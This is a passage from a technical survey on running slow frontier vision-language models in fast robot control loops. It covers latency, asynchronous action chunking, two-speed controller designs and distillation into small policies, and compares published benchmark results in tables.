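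The evidence on slow feedback is the least complete. In the tube task without touch, GPT-6 Astra failed more than two thirds of the time even though it looked again after every one to five control steps, so frequent observation was not enough. Practice on EBench also helped without making the model any faster. But these experiments ran in simulation, and EBench pauses while the model computes. On a real arm, the force on a jammed peg could build up during that time. A fair test would give the same model the same touch images and lessons on a real arm, with and without a fast controller that limits the force.

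## Running a slow model in a fast control loop

Most tests of frontier models run in simulators that pause while the model computes, but a real robot's surroundings keep moving. VLAs commonly control robots at 50 Hz, so each control step lasts 20 milliseconds. If a model takes 100 milliseconds to turn an image into an action, the image is five steps old when the robot acts on it, and an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second has traveled 5 cm since the camera took the picture. One call to GPT-6 Astra reportedly takes 18.56 seconds on average, or 928 steps. The same arm would travel more than nine meters in that time, so in practice it has to stop and wait.

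### Call times of frontier models

徐 attributes the figure of 18.56 seconds per call to Nvidia's Astranomy project and says it applies when GPT-6 Astra generates the robot's movements itself. 徐 also says a loading job on a BMW production line has a cycle time of 37 seconds, so two calls would leave no time for the robot to move.

Researchers who timed the model in their own tests mostly got results in the same range. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports the average time per call over 7,563 calls. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, timed several systems on 240 episodes each. The slowest calls to GPT-6 Astra came from a locomotion test in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*.

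| Test | Model | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|
| ManipScope | StarVLA, a trained robot model | 0.3 s |
| ManipScope | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12.4 s |
| ManipScope | GPT-6 Astra | 13.2 s |
| Memory tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 18.3 s |
| Astranomy | GPT-6 Astra | 18.6 s |
| Locomotion | GPT-6 Astra | 39.9 s |
| ManipScope | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.3 s |

The locomotion test needed 250 calls for 30 seconds of movement, which adds up to about two and three-quarter hours of waiting.

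Response times vary widely around these averages. In the touch experiments by Yang and colleagues, some responses took more than 90 seconds, including time spent waiting at the provider. The times also depend on how a call is defined. *AgentRoboCritic* measures from the end of the last observation to the start of the next movement, which includes any tool calls the model makes to look something up.

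A newer model can save time by completing a task in fewer calls, even if each call is only slightly faster. On ManipScope, GPT-6.2 Astra was 6 percent faster per call than GPT-6 Astra and needed 16 calls per episode instead of 25, which cut model time per episode from 329 to 196 seconds. Both succeeded in about 76 percent of episodes. StarVLA used 5 seconds of model time per episode and succeeded in 26 percent.

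### Where the delay comes from

Lu and colleagues include image encoding, action generation and network transfer in their measure of latency. For π0 on a consumer graphics card, encoding and generation together take 73 milliseconds, and a slow network can add more than that. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists latency estimates for π0 on different hardware and connections.

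| Where π0 runs | Estimated latency | Whole steps at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center processor, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Consumer graphics card, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Small processor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Data-center processor over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Data-center processor over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Slow cloud service over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

By these estimates, a robot can get its actions sooner from a powerful processor over a good connection than from its onboard processor. The estimates are based on what the hardware can do, and ordinary software is often much slower. In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 273 milliseconds for the newer π0.5 on the same type of consumer card, without a network.

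Even a slow network connection accounts for only a small part of a frontier model's total delay. Most of the delay probably comes from generating tokens, because the model reasons at length before it answers. Tsinghua roboticist Huazhe Xu reports that GPT-6 Astra reasons for about as long on simple tasks as on complex ones.

Faster token generation should therefore shorten each call considerably. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). If the whole 18.56 seconds shrank by a factor of eight, a call would take 2.3 seconds, or 116 control steps. If two of those seconds were spent on images and the network and did not shrink, the call would take 4.1 seconds.

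Frontier models add little to the time the arm spends moving. In the real-robot trials by Bagherieh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 took 94 seconds on average to put a Rubik's Cube to the left of a bowl. The arm moved for 22 of those seconds, about as long as the 18 to 20 seconds the two trained models needed in total. Across all twelve tasks, successful trials took 280 seconds on average, 69 for moving and 211 for reasoning.

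### Pauses and reaction time

The simplest way to run a slow model is synchronous execution, or stop-and-wait. The robot sends an observation, waits motionless for a chunk of actions, executes it and sends the next observation. With a latency of 0.1 seconds and half-second chunks, the robot stands still for a sixth of the time. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra planned movements of one to three seconds at a time. With two-second movements and calls of 18.56 seconds, a robot would stand still 90 percent of the time.

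In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk of actions while the robot executes the current one. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with chunks of five actions and a delay of two steps. The model starts with the image from step 1 and finishes at step 3. The robot has spent those two steps on the old chunk, so it discards the first two actions of the new chunk, which are out of date, and continues with the third.

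The robot avoids pauses only if the current chunk lasts at least as long as the computation. For a latency *L* and a control period Δ*t*, the delay in whole steps is *d* = ⌊*L*/Δ*t*⌋. If the model produces *H* actions per chunk and the robot executes *s* of them before switching to the next chunk, then Lu and colleagues' conditions are

$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{\Delta t} \right\rceil \;\le\; s \;\le\; H - d$$

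The lower limit ensures that the robot has actions to execute until the next chunk is ready. The upper limit accounts for the first *d* actions of every chunk, which are useless by the time they arrive. At 50 Hz and a latency of 100 milliseconds, the robot must execute at least 5 actions per chunk, and the model must produce at least 10. π0 produces 50, which is enough for latencies of up to half a second. At a latency of 18.56 seconds, a chunk would need at least 1,856 actions, or 37 seconds of planned movement.

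Planning that far ahead is unreliable. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5's errors within a chunk peak when the robot changes from one kind of movement to another, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. The peaks grow as chunks get longer, since the model has to predict further in advance when the change will happen. Training the model to predict these moments explicitly let a real robot use chunks four times as long and reduced its idle time about fivefold. This is useful for a VLA, but a 37-second plan would cover several complete grasps.

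Overlapping reasoning with movement can't save much time when a robot's model takes longer to reason than its arm takes to move. Even if Bagherieh and colleagues' system did all its moving while it reasoned, the average trial would still take 211 seconds, down from 280.

An arm that never pauses can still react slowly. If someone nudges the cup just after the camera has taken a picture, the robot cannot respond until the model has processed the next one. With overlap, a new computation starts once per chunk, so for a chunk that the robot executes for a duration *E*, the reaction time is between *L* and *L* + *E*, with an average of

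$$L + 0.5E$$

The average for stop-and-wait was 1.5*L* + 0.5*E*, so overlap saves half the latency at most.

| Model | Latency | Movement per chunk | Average reaction, stop-and-wait | Average reaction, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.40 s | 0.35 s |
| Small policy | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.20 s | 0.15 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.56 s | 2 s | 28.8 s | Pauses unavoidable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.56 s | 18.56 s | 37.1 s | 27.8 s |

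Shortening the chunks helps the small policy more than overlapping does. Switching GPT-6 Astra from two-second movements with pauses to continuous movement would cut its average reaction time by only one second, because the chunks would have to be much longer.

### Jerks between chunks

Naive overlap, which switches to the new chunk when it is ready, makes the robot jerk. The model computes each chunk without information about what the robot will do in the meantime. If the old chunk takes the gripper around the left side of a cup and the new one takes it around the right, the gripper changes direction abruptly at the switch.

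Suppose the delay is three steps, during which the gripper's position will be 10, 11 and 12 mm. The new chunk begins 10, 9, 8, 7, 6. The robot discards the first three values and jumps from 12 to 7, reversing direction at 25 cm per second. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Action ControlNet*, point out that such jerks can shift the point where the robot touches an object, which is enough to make a task like wiping a table fail.

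Real-time chunking, which Kevin Black and two colleagues published in 2025, makes the new chunk agree with the movement already under way. As Agouzoul explains it, the method treats this as filling in the missing part of a picture:

1. The robot sends an observation and continues with the old chunk.
2. The system notes the next *d* actions of the old chunk, which the robot will execute before the answer arrives. These are now fixed.
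3. The model generates a new chunk by flow matching. At each step, the system estimates what the finished chunk would look like and compares its beginning with the fixed actions.
4. It adjusts the whole chunk to reduce the difference. The adjustment is strongest at the beginning and fades out gradually, so later actions are free to follow the new observation.
5. When the chunk is ready, the robot skips the fixed part, which it has already executed, and continues with the rest.

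For a partly finished chunk *A*<sup>τ</sup>, the estimate in the third step is

$$\hat A = A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

In the example, the new chunk might now be 10, 11, 12, 12, 11, 9. The gripper still turns around, but it slows down first.

This works with an existing model without retraining, but every denoising step needs extra computation to find out how a change in the noisy chunk would affect the finished one. For SmolVLA, a small open VLA, Agouzoul measured 470 milliseconds per chunk instead of 405, which adds three control steps of delay.

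A later version moves this work into training. For each training example, the system picks a delay *d* at random, with short delays more common than long ones. It gives the network the first *d* recorded actions without any noise and has it predict only the others:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=d}^{H-1}\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, A_{0:d})_i - (A_i - \varepsilon_i) \big\|^2$$

The network learns to continue a movement that has already started. The system supplies the fixed actions in the same way on the robot, and generating a chunk takes no longer than before.

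### A comparison under delay

In May 2026, Agouzoul compared both versions of real-time chunking with naive overlap and two other remedies, VLASH and A2C2. VLASH adds the fixed actions to the arm's current position to calculate where the arm will be when the new chunk starts, and gives the model that position with the old image. A2C2 leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network that uses the newest image at every control step to add a correction to the planned action.

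The main manipulation test used SmolVLA on the 40 simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, with 400 trials for each method and delay. The success rates are approximate.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive overlap | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking with delay simulated in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

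A 20-step delay is realistic. At 50 Hz it lasts 400 milliseconds, almost exactly the time SmolVLA needed per chunk on an older graphics card. Naive overlap lost five sixths of its successes even though LIBERO's objects stay still unless the robot moves them, so much of the damage from delay comes from the robot's own movement.

VLASH's result is too favorable because its predicted arm positions came from recorded data that a real robot would not have. Real-time chunking scores high even without delay, when it has nothing to correct, so part of its lead must have another cause.

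The methods ranked differently in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulation with fast-moving objects and shorter chunks, though A2C2 still came first. It solved more than 90 percent of problems at a delay of 8 steps, while naive overlap solved fewer than 40 percent. Simulating the delay during training worked much better than it had on LIBERO, and the range of delays covered in training made little difference.

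Guo and Guo also tested several of these methods on Kinetix. At a delay of four steps, naive overlap succeeded 46 percent of the time, real-time chunking 61 percent and the trained version 70 percent. On Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks, the same three methods scored 70, 71 and 73 percent at a delay of 15 steps, so some tasks hardly benefit. Their own method adds a small network that feeds information about what the robot did during the delay into a mostly frozen action generator. It came close to the trained version on both benchmarks while training about a fifth of the parameters.

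Agouzoul recommends real-time chunking for short delays when retraining is not possible, its trained version for short chunks, and A2C2 for long ones. The advice about A2C2 is the least certain because it rests on simulation. *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2C2 succeeded in 24 of 60 trials on two real arms, while SmolVLA succeeded in 39.

### Two-speed designs

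Two-speed designs run a large model at a low rate to work out what the robot should do, and a small network at a high rate to produce the motor commands. The large model can run less often because facts such as what an object is (a cup, for example) and what the task is for change slowly, while the right motor command changes at every step.

Helix, which the humanoid robot company Figure announced in February 2025, is a well-known example of pairing a large, slow model with a small, fast one. According to Figure, its 7-billion-parameter vision-language model runs at 7 to 9 Hz and condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers. An 80-million-parameter network turns that list, together with current camera images and joint positions, into commands at 200 Hz, or about 25 commands for every update from the large model.

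Yan and colleagues show that an existing VLA can work in a similar way without a new backbone. They split the model after it interprets the images and instruction and before it generates actions. The first part stores each new result in memory. At every control step, the second part reads the latest stored result, along with the arm's current position and most recent actions. During training, they paired actions with stored results up to about a second old so that the second part learned to work with outdated information.

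They applied this to UniVLA, an open VLA, and ran each version through 60 trials on real arms.

| | Original UniVLA | Split UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of action updates | 3.4 Hz | 35.6 Hz |
| Success on six real tasks | 78.3% (47 of 60) | 93.3% (56 of 60) |
| Average completion time on one of the arms | 17.4 s | 13.1 s |

The improvement in success is probably real, although 60 trials are too few to be sure. But speed does not replace a good model, since the original π0.5, run in the ordinary way, succeeded in 57 of 60 trials on the same tasks.

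The fast part of this system receives the arm's position at every step, but it gets its information about the scene from the slow part. It can correct for an arm that has moved less than planned, but it can't detect that the cup has moved until the slow part has processed a new image.

Chen and colleagues' system, RAVEL, also updates its interpretation of the scene slowly, but a small image encoder sends current camera images straight to the action generator. Normally, all the actions in a chunk pass through ten steps of flow matching together, and the robot has to wait for the last step. RAVEL instead keeps a queue in which the next action is almost finished and the most distant one is still pure noise. At each control step, it improves every action in the queue once, sends the first one to the robot and adds a new noisy one at the end.

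Lu and colleagues found that the first actions in a chunk are easier to generate than later ones, because the current situation largely determines them. Their method, FASTER, finishes the first action in one step instead of ten and sends it immediately, while the model generates the rest. This shortens only action generation, so the robot still has to wait for the model to encode the image.

The queue cut the time from an observation to π0.5's first action from 273 to 93 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues then tested RAVEL on a simulated benchmark in which objects keep moving while the model computes. Starting from a model made for this benchmark, RAVEL succeeded in 44.1 percent of 1,800 episodes without the shortcut for current images and 46.9 percent with it. The model's own asynchronous method reached 35.5 percent. RAVEL's lead over that method is too large to attribute to chance, but the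 extra gain from the shortcut could be chance. Even with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, the robot failed to catch or place the moving object in more than half of the episodes.

### Smooth motion from an old image

Suppose someone moves the cup 5 cm while the model is computing. With naive overlap, the gripper jerks and reaches for the cup's old position. Real-time chunking makes the motion smooth, but the gripper still goes to the old position. VLASH and the split UniVLA use a more accurate arm position, but they also miss the cup. The robot can correct its course only after a model has processed a newer image. The large model does this at its next update, while A2C2 and RAVEL do it sooner with a small network.

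Jiang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by predicting what the camera will show when the new chunk starts. FutureRTC uses the fixed actions to calculate how the arm will move, shifts the corresponding parts of the encoded image, and fills in areas that the arm will uncover. The VLA then plans from this predicted view. The prediction can account for the arm's movement, which caused so much trouble on LIBERO, but not for a person who is about to push the cup, because the fixed actions contain no information about that person.

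Many of these methods also need access to the model's internals. Real-time chunking has to intervene between flow-matching steps, and the split UniVLA reads intermediate results. A frontier model that runs on its provider's computers and answers in text allows neither. A harness could still have the model plan the next movement during the current one. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest doing this and running feedback loops on the robot's side of the connection.

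A local loop helps most when the frontier model's decisions stay valid for a while. The choice of which cup to fetch will usually still be right after 18 seconds, but a target pose for the gripper may not be. If the model selects the cup and a small controller tracks it in the camera image, the robot can adjust within a fraction of a second when the cup is nudged. With only coordinates from the model, the robot will reach for the cup's old position however fast its controller runs.

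## Training small, fast controllers from large models

A frontier model that takes 18 seconds to answer can still help a robot react within a fraction of a second if a smaller network learns from it before the robot starts work. In this process, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A slow teacher makes training take longer but doesn't slow the robot's reactions.

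| Route | What the teacher supplies | How the student uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying outputs or internal features | Its action for each observation, or the intermediate results behind it | Learns to reproduce them |
| Generated demonstrations | Recordings of tasks it completed | Imitates them like human recordings |
| Guided reinforcement learning | A rough plan or a reward | Finds the movements by trial and error |
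| Compressing a VLA | Some of its own parameters | Starts as a shortened copy and retrains |

### What the student learns to match

In basic imitation, the training data *D* consists of observations *o*, instructions *ℓ* and recorded actions *a*. The student, a policy *π*<sub>θ</sub>, minimizes

$$L_{\text{imitate}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

The loss is low when the student gives the recorded action a high probability, whether a person or a model performed it.

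If researchers can read the teacher's probabilities *π*<sub>T</sub>, the student can match all of them:

$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell)\sim D}\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid o,\ell)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid o,\ell)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell)}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.55 to passing a cup on the left, 0.44 to passing it on the right and 0.01 to driving straight into it. A recording of one pass on the left contains no information about the alternatives. Matching the probabilities teaches the student that the right side is almost as good and that straight ahead is bad. A VLA that uses flow matching predicts a direction instead of probabilities, so Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Shallow-π*, minimize the squared difference between the two models' directions:

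$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \ell) - v_T(A^\tau, o, \ell) \big\|^2$$

The student can also copy the teacher's internal features. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) adds a loss term that aligns the features of a 0.8-billion-parameter policy with those of an existing world model. The policy reached 97.9 percent on the LIBERO benchmark, 2.6 points more than without the extra term, and the robot doesn't need the world model after training. Copying probabilities or features requires access to the teacher's internals, but a frontier model that returns only text can still supply demonstrations, plans and rewards.

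A student can learn the teacher's movements, including its corrections, in situations like those in the training data. It doesn't learn the teacher's reasoning or any knowledge that never affected a recorded action. If the teacher spends 18 seconds working out which object is the odd one out, the recording contains only a movement toward that object. Students also drift, like other policies trained by imitation. Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026) therefore warn in *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* that a student can predict recorded actions accurately and still fail completely when it controls the robot.

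If a large model never completes a task, it can't provide successful examples for training a smaller controller. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 25 simulated jobs from trades such as manufacturing and laboratory work. None of the models completed any of the jobs.

### Demonstrations by GPT-6 Astra

Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, had GPT-6 Astra record demonstrations on a real SO-101, an arm with five joints and a gripper. The tasks were operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. The model studied five human demonstrations of a task and then worked without help.

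In an initial test with a one-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra stacked the cups in eight of ten attempts but closed the lid in only two. Claude Fable 5 never closed it. The researchers then added short examples of corrections, each starting from a small error, such as a gripper off to one side of its target, and showing how to adjust. They supplied 8 for each of the two easier tasks and 16 for each of the others. GPT-6 Astra then stacked the cups every time and closed the lid in five of ten attempts, and Fable 5 closed it in two. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the gains on the lid, but they fit the RoboDojo results, where a flawless demonstration didn't help GPT-6 Astra.

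Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of π0.5, each on 40 demonstrations per task. One version learned from 20 human and 20 generated demonstrations, and the other learned from 40 human ones.

| Task | 20 human + 20 generated | 40 human |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a claw machine | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stacking cups | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Folding a cloth | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Closing a lid | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
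| Total | 41 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

Half as many human demonstrations were enough, as the Bitter Lesson argument would predict, but the evidence is weak. With only 80 trials per version, the true success rates could differ by about 15 percentage points in either direction despite the equal totals. The researchers also didn't train a version on the 20 human demonstrations alone. If that version had also succeeded 41 times, the generated demonstrations would have added nothing. π0.5 had also learned from a great deal of robot data before this experiment, so the results can't show what a student model would learn from a frontier model without that earlier training.

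Generating the data was slow, with episodes often taking tens of minutes and some more than 100. For Zhao and colleagues' robot, 50 human demonstrations took about ten minutes of recording. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't need a person at the controls, and it became more efficient when it could reuse parts of its earlier successes. On the lid task, time and cost fell by more than half between the first and second successful episodes. On the cup task, the cost of a successful episode fell from about $18 to $7 between the second and the third.

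These figures leave out failed attempts. The lid task succeeded in five of ten attempts, so each usable recording comes with one failure on average, which also uses robot time and model calls. More data would be most useful for this task, because even the policy trained on 40 human demonstrations closed the lid in only 2 of 20 trials.

### The teacher as instructor

Kim and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra while the robot worked, to turn camera images into short instructions that the fine-tuned π0.5 carried out, much as in two-speed designs. Success rose from 41 to 52 of 80 trials. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in thirteen.

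The time savings are clearer, with successful runs taking roughly 40 to 60 percent less time than when GPT-6 Astra moved the arm itself. The average time to fold the cloth fell from 31.4 to 16.3 minutes, and both arrangements succeeded in 55 percent of trials. Folding is still very slow because the robot pauses whenever GPT-6 Astra reasons. The averages exclude failed runs and hardware repairs.

The student isn't especially fast either. It ran on a remote computer and was meant to supply 30 actions a second, but it supplied between 18.5 and 19.9 in bench tests.

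### Training the student to follow instructions

This arrangement works only if the student can follow the frontier model's instructions. Robot datasets often describe a whole task in one sentence, while a frontier model may generate instructions for a single movement or word the same instruction in several ways. Kim and colleagues therefore relabeled existing simulated demonstrations at three levels of detail. For a task in which the robot moves an apple and a banana from a cabinet into a bowl, the top level describes the whole task, the middle level a subtask such as transferring the apple, and the lowest level a single movement such as lifting the apple.

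For the lowest level, software used the motion of the arm and gripper to detect where each movement began and ended. This produced 27,113 segments from 4,100 episodes. Claude Opus 5 then wrote descriptions in four styles, from terse commands to conversational requests.

The researchers trained versions of π0.5 on different combinations of these labels and tested each combination for 480 episodes on ten multi-step kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa 365 benchmark. They also used seven tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, which are so hard that the researchers report partial credit instead of success. Either a person wrote the list of subtasks in advance, or Fable 5 wrote it at the start of the episode. When Fable 5 wrote the list, a smaller vision-language model watched the camera images and decided when to move on to the next instruction.

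| Instructions used in training | RoboCasa, person's plan | RoboCasa, Fable 5's plan | BEHAVIOR-1K, Fable 5's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | 40.6% | 38.1% | 8.4% |
| Whole task and subtasks | 41.7% | 40.2% | 9.1% |
| All three levels | 45.6% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| Subtasks in varied wording | 42.5% | 40.6% | 10.3% |
| All three levels in varied wording | 51.7% | 48.5% | 14.3% |

A policy given only the whole task as its instruction succeeded in 16.9 percent of RoboCasa episodes, so breaking the task into subtasks brought the largest gain. Detail and varied wording together added about ten more points with Fable 5's plans, which is too much to be chance. The BEHAVIOR-1K results need more caution because the policies trained on subtasks and those trained on all three levels have identical scores, to three decimals, for both training runs and both kinds of plan. That is improbable for separately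 trained policies and may be a copying error.

Follow-up tests suggest why the labels helped. When told to "move the arm down", the policy trained on subtasks moved far enough in 11 percent of trials, while the policy trained on all three levels did so in 78 percent. When Fable 5 reworded its own instructions, success fell from 39.2 to 35.0 percent for the policy trained on subtasks, but only from 49.2 to 48.3 percent for the policy trained on all levels with varied wording. All the test tasks also appeared in the training data, although the RoboCasa kitchens were new. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn to follow instructions better, but not that it can use them to do an unfamiliar task.

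### A game that combines both experiments

In a final test, the SO-101 arm built crosswords from letter cubes on a board of 36 squares. It earned two points for each cube on its intended square and two for each valid word. Over five one-hour games, GPT-6 Astra averaged 8.0 points when it moved the arm itself and 14.4 when it instructed a fine-tuned π0.5. Richer instructions in training raised the average to 15.6, a small gain given that there were only five games.

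The student did better than GPT-6 Astra because it got more done in the same time. In one recorded hour of direct control by GPT-6 Astra, the arm spent 2 minutes and 40 seconds carrying out actions, compared with a little over 9 minutes in an hour with the student. The student was not more accurate. In separate trials, it picked up and placed a cube on the first try in 10 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 of 20 for GPT-6 Astra.

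Language was also a bottleneck. When the researchers forbade GPT-6 Astra to name squares, it had to use phrases like "to the left of the B cube", which can leave the intended square unclear. The average then fell to 2.8 points, or to 5.6 with the richer training.

### Students trained only on generated data

Kim and colleagues say GPT-6 Astra generated the crossword demonstrations. However, they list training policies entirely on generated recordings as future work, and they didn't compare the crossword policy with one trained on human demonstrations.

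Aggarwal and Welleck ran a more direct test in simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that read the exact positions of objects from the simulator and sent ordinary commands to the robot. One program used two arms to remove the lid of a gift box. Such a program can run from thousands of starting arrangements without calling the model again, which costs less than having a frontier model work through every episode. The researchers kept the successful runs and trained π0.5 on only the camera images and robot states. On two gift-box tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 0 to 53 percent.

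The student learned to do from images what its teacher had done with exact positions. A real kitchen has no simulator to supply those positions, so this method needs a simulation accurate enough for the learned skill to carry over to a real robot. *KnowDemo* (2026) provides some evidence that this transfer can work. π0.5 learned only from simulated demonstrations, which software generated from videos of people, and then succeeded in 50 to 70 percent of 20 real trials per task. The tasks included putting two pieces of fruit in place and closing a microwave. The robot failed when the microwave or a drawer cabinet stood far from its positions in the generated data.

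Both studies again used π0.5, which already had robot training, as the student. They show that a pretrained robot model can learn a new task without human demonstrations on the robot, which goes further than the 20-plus-20 comparison.

### A student without robot pretraining

The student in *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) was Qwen3.5-2B, a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that had never trained on robot data. The paper reduced robot control to a few text commands, such as "move left", "move down" and "grasp". Software turns each movement command into a step of about 2 cm. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use these commands without any training, and the student learned to predict the next command by basic imitation.

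The training data was 164 episodes on two types of real arm. In some episodes, people steered the arm with a keyboard, and frontier models produced the rest. Chen and colleagues count the episodes by robot but not by who gave the commands, so it's unclear how much the student learned from frontier models. Training took less than two hours on one data-center processor. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on the same episodes, converted into continuous movements.

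| Test on real arms | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-2B | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pick-and-place tasks | 89% | 86% | 39% |
| Stacking blocks and inserting a peg | 82% | 65% | 18% |
| Two tasks that require reasoning | 85% | 10% | 0% |
| The same two, with instructions from Gemini | – | 70% | 5% |

The student nearly matched the frontier model on pick-and-place, and it handled a teddy bear and a chess piece that weren't in its training data. The reasoning tasks were finding a block under one of three cups and arranging letters to spell "SHOW". The student nearly always failed these tasks alone, but it succeeded in 70 percent of trials when Gemini broke the task into steps. It had learned the movements from the recordings but still needed the large model to work out what to do.

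The comparison with π0.5 is less informative than it looks because the episodes consist of separate steps, each in one direction, which suits a model that outputs text commands and probably suits π0.5 badly. After additional training on finer movements, π0.5 rose from 18 to 62 percent on stacking and insertion. For these tasks, the other two models took steps of 1 cm instead of 2 cm, which raised the student from 40 to 65 percent without retraining.

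### Plans and rewards for trial and error

Demonstrations are hard to get for a robot hand with many joints, because people can't steer one precisely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a reward, which engineers usually write separately for each task. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues (2025) calculated the reward from a plan generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

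The model receives a picture and an instruction such as "hammer three times". It marks a few useful points, such as the head and handle of the hammer, and writes a rough path for each point and for the robot's wrist. A small network then practices in simulation. If *k* is the number of points, *x̂<sub>i</sub>* the position of point *i* and *x̃<sub>i</sub>* its planned position, the reward at each moment is

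$$r = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\hat x_i - \tilde x_i\|\Big) + \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N+\epsilon}\Big)$$

The first term rewards the network for keeping the object on its path. It equals 1 when every point is in place, and the constant *β* sets how quickly it falls with distance. With *β* = 10 per meter, an average error of 5 cm gives 0.61. The second term rises with *N*, the number of fingertips touching something. Ignoring the tiny constant *ε*, it is 0.37 for one fingertip and 0.78 for four. The simulator counts the contacts, so the real hand doesn't need touch sensors for this.

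The plan also guides the search. The network makes only limited corrections to the planned wrist positions, so even its first attempts take place near the hammer. It controls the fingers itself, because the plan contains nothing about them.

de Bakker and colleagues transferred the networks to a real hand with 16 joints without further training. They succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at placing a bottle on a plate, 17 of 20 at sliding a box to a bottle and 13 of 20 at hammering. Each set of 20 used only four plans, repeated five times, so the results are weak evidence about how often a new plan works. In simulation, where the researchers tested eight tasks, the most common failure was that the hand couldn't follow the path, which happened in 26 percent of attempts. The model marked the wrong points in 5 percent.

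Here the student receives the positions of points, which separate software tracks in the camera image, and inherits no understanding of language or images. It needs a new plan for every new arrangement of objects, and each plan takes one to two minutes. People still build the simulation, tell the model which kinds of points to mark and set how far the object may stray before a practice run ends. They no longer have to record demonstrations or write a separate reward for every task.

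### Smaller copies of a VLA

When the teacher is a VLA, researchers usually have its parameters and can build a smaller version from them. Jeon and colleagues cut π0 and π0.5 from 18 layers to 6, keeping evenly spaced layers. Removing layers saves more time than giving the network less of the image to process, because layers must be computed one after another. The researchers then retrained the smaller models to match the recorded actions, the teacher's predicted directions, and the parts of the image and instruction that the teacher used for each action.

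Shi and colleagues trained a new network with 158 million parameters to copy the actions of OpenVLA, which has 7 billion. They used only OpenVLA's successful episodes and had a vision-language model describe what was happening in each image, for example that the gripper was carrying a bowl toward a plate. The smaller network used these descriptions only during training. *ActDistill* (2025) also starts from OpenVLA and includes tests on a real robot arm.

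| Change | Success before → after | Computing time before → after |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 cut to 6 layers, simulation | 96% → 95% | 25.5 → 11.3 ms |
| π0 cut to 6 layers, real arms | 23 of 40 → 34 of 40 | 364 → 110 ms |
| OpenVLA to 158 million parameters, simulation | 74.0% → 73.8% | 262 → 80 ms |
| OpenVLA with *ActDistill*, real arm | 62.5% → 62.5% | 10.2 → 6.3 s |

The real-arm tests of π0 used moving targets, such as a hole on a slowly turning table. The smaller model did better than the original π0 because it could act on a newer image. With the original, the gripper traveled over 2 cm further on outdated information. SmolVLA, designed as a small model from the start, succeeded in only 12 of 40 trials.

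Much of the smaller model's ability seems to come from the layers it kept. In another simulated test, a six-layer version of π0.5 reached 93.0 percent when trained only on the recorded actions, and 94.6 percent when also trained to match the teacher.

The descriptions in Shi and colleagues' study appear to matter more. The student succeeded in 73.8 percent of trials with them and 66.7 percent without them. That gap is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried four settings for the version with descriptions and reported the best one for each group of tasks. They reused those settings with π0.5 as the teacher, and the student scored 94.5 percent to the teacher's 90.5. A student can outperform its teacher because it never trains on the teacher's failures. It can also smooth out erratic behavior. Over 240 images from one episode, OpenVLA briefly reversed its gripper command 27 times, while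 the student did so once.

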